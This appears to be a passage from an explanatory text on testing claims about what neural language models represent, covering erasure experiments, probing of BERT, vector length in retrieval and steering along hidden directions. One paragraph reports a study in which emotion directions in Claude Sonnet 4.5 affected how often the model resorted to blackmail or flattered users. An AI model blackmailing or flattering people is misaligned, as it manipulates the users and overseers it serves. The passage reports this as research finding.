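| A word raised the score | Delete the word or replace it with a neutral one | The score falls |
| A vector's length matters | Change the length and keep the direction | The output changes in the predicted way |
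| A direction carries a property that the model uses | Remove that direction from the hidden vectors | Behaviour that needs the property gets worse, and removing a random direction does less harm |
| Two texts are similar because of a pair of words | Replace one of the two words | The similarity falls |
| Nearest words describe what a hidden unit detects | Run texts with and without those words | The unit responds more strongly to the listed words |

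Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016) introduced a general version of this method in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*. They set parts of a network's input to zero and measured the change in the probability of the right answer. In the negative review "flat, but with a revelatory performance by michelle williams", deleting "revelatory" raised the probability that the model assigned to the correct label. A plausible explanation that listed only negative words would have missed the effect of "revelatory".

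They also erased single entries of word vectors. With GloVe vectors of 50 entries, the 31st entry mattered far more than the others on almost every task, from finding parts of speech to recognising names. Its size was related to word frequency (R-squared of 0.55). When they removed that entry and retrained the network, the 26th entry, also related to frequency, became dominant. When they removed both and retrained, accuracy didn't drop.

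The first network depended on the 31st entry, but the task didn't require it, because other entries held enough of the same information. Erasing part of a trained network shows what that network uses, while retraining without that part shows whether a new network needs it. A single entry is also an arbitrary target, since rotating the vectors would spread its information over all 50 entries. Zero may also be an unusual value for an entry, in which case some of the damage comes from the unusual input rather than the missing information. Deleting words can cause the same problem by making sentences ungrammatical.

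Yanai Elazar and colleagues applied the idea to directions in 2021. They removed properties such as part of speech from BERT's hidden vectors until a linear probe could no longer find them, then checked how well BERT could still predict missing words. A probe's accuracy on a property did not predict how much removing that property worsened BERT's predictions. This is direct evidence for the demanding view, because the experiment measured both how well a probe could read a property and how much BERT used it.

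Feng and Watanabe made the cleanest recent test of length. They took a Contriever model trained with the length of document vectors and compared two ways of scoring the same vectors. The model got 33.4 with the dot product and 27.3 with the cosine, which removes document length, so its ranking depended on length. In Qwen3, including document length made results worse, so a model's output can depend on length even when length is a poor guide to relevance.

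Two studies from 2026 changed hidden vectors along particular directions. Nicholas Sofroniew and colleagues found directions for emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and reported that these directions affected how often the model resorted to blackmail or flattered users. In 25 models, Valen Tagliabue, Leonard Dung and Cameron Berg found a direction that separates descriptions of pain from other sentences. Adding it to the residual stream led models to produce first-person statements of worthlessness and failure.

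Barenholtz repeated the reading part of both studies with averaged word vectors. These vectors separated pain sentences from control sentences with an AUC of 0.85 to 0.88, compared with 0.91 to 1.00 for the language models. They were also enough to identify twelve emotions in stories that did not name the emotion. Reading pain or emotion from a model's hidden vectors is therefore weak evidence that the model has more than word associations. The behavioural results are harder to dismiss, because they show that changing these directions changes what the model does.

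Adding a direction can change a model's output even if the model doesn't use that direction when it processes ordinary text. Suppose that, in the classifier whose score is twice the first entry, that entry is zero for every real document. Adding to the entry would change the score, although the entry had never affected a real decision. An intervention can also push a hidden vector further than any text would. To show that a model normally relies on a direction, researchers need to remove it while the model processes ordinary text and check that the relevant behaviour changes more than when they remove a random direction.
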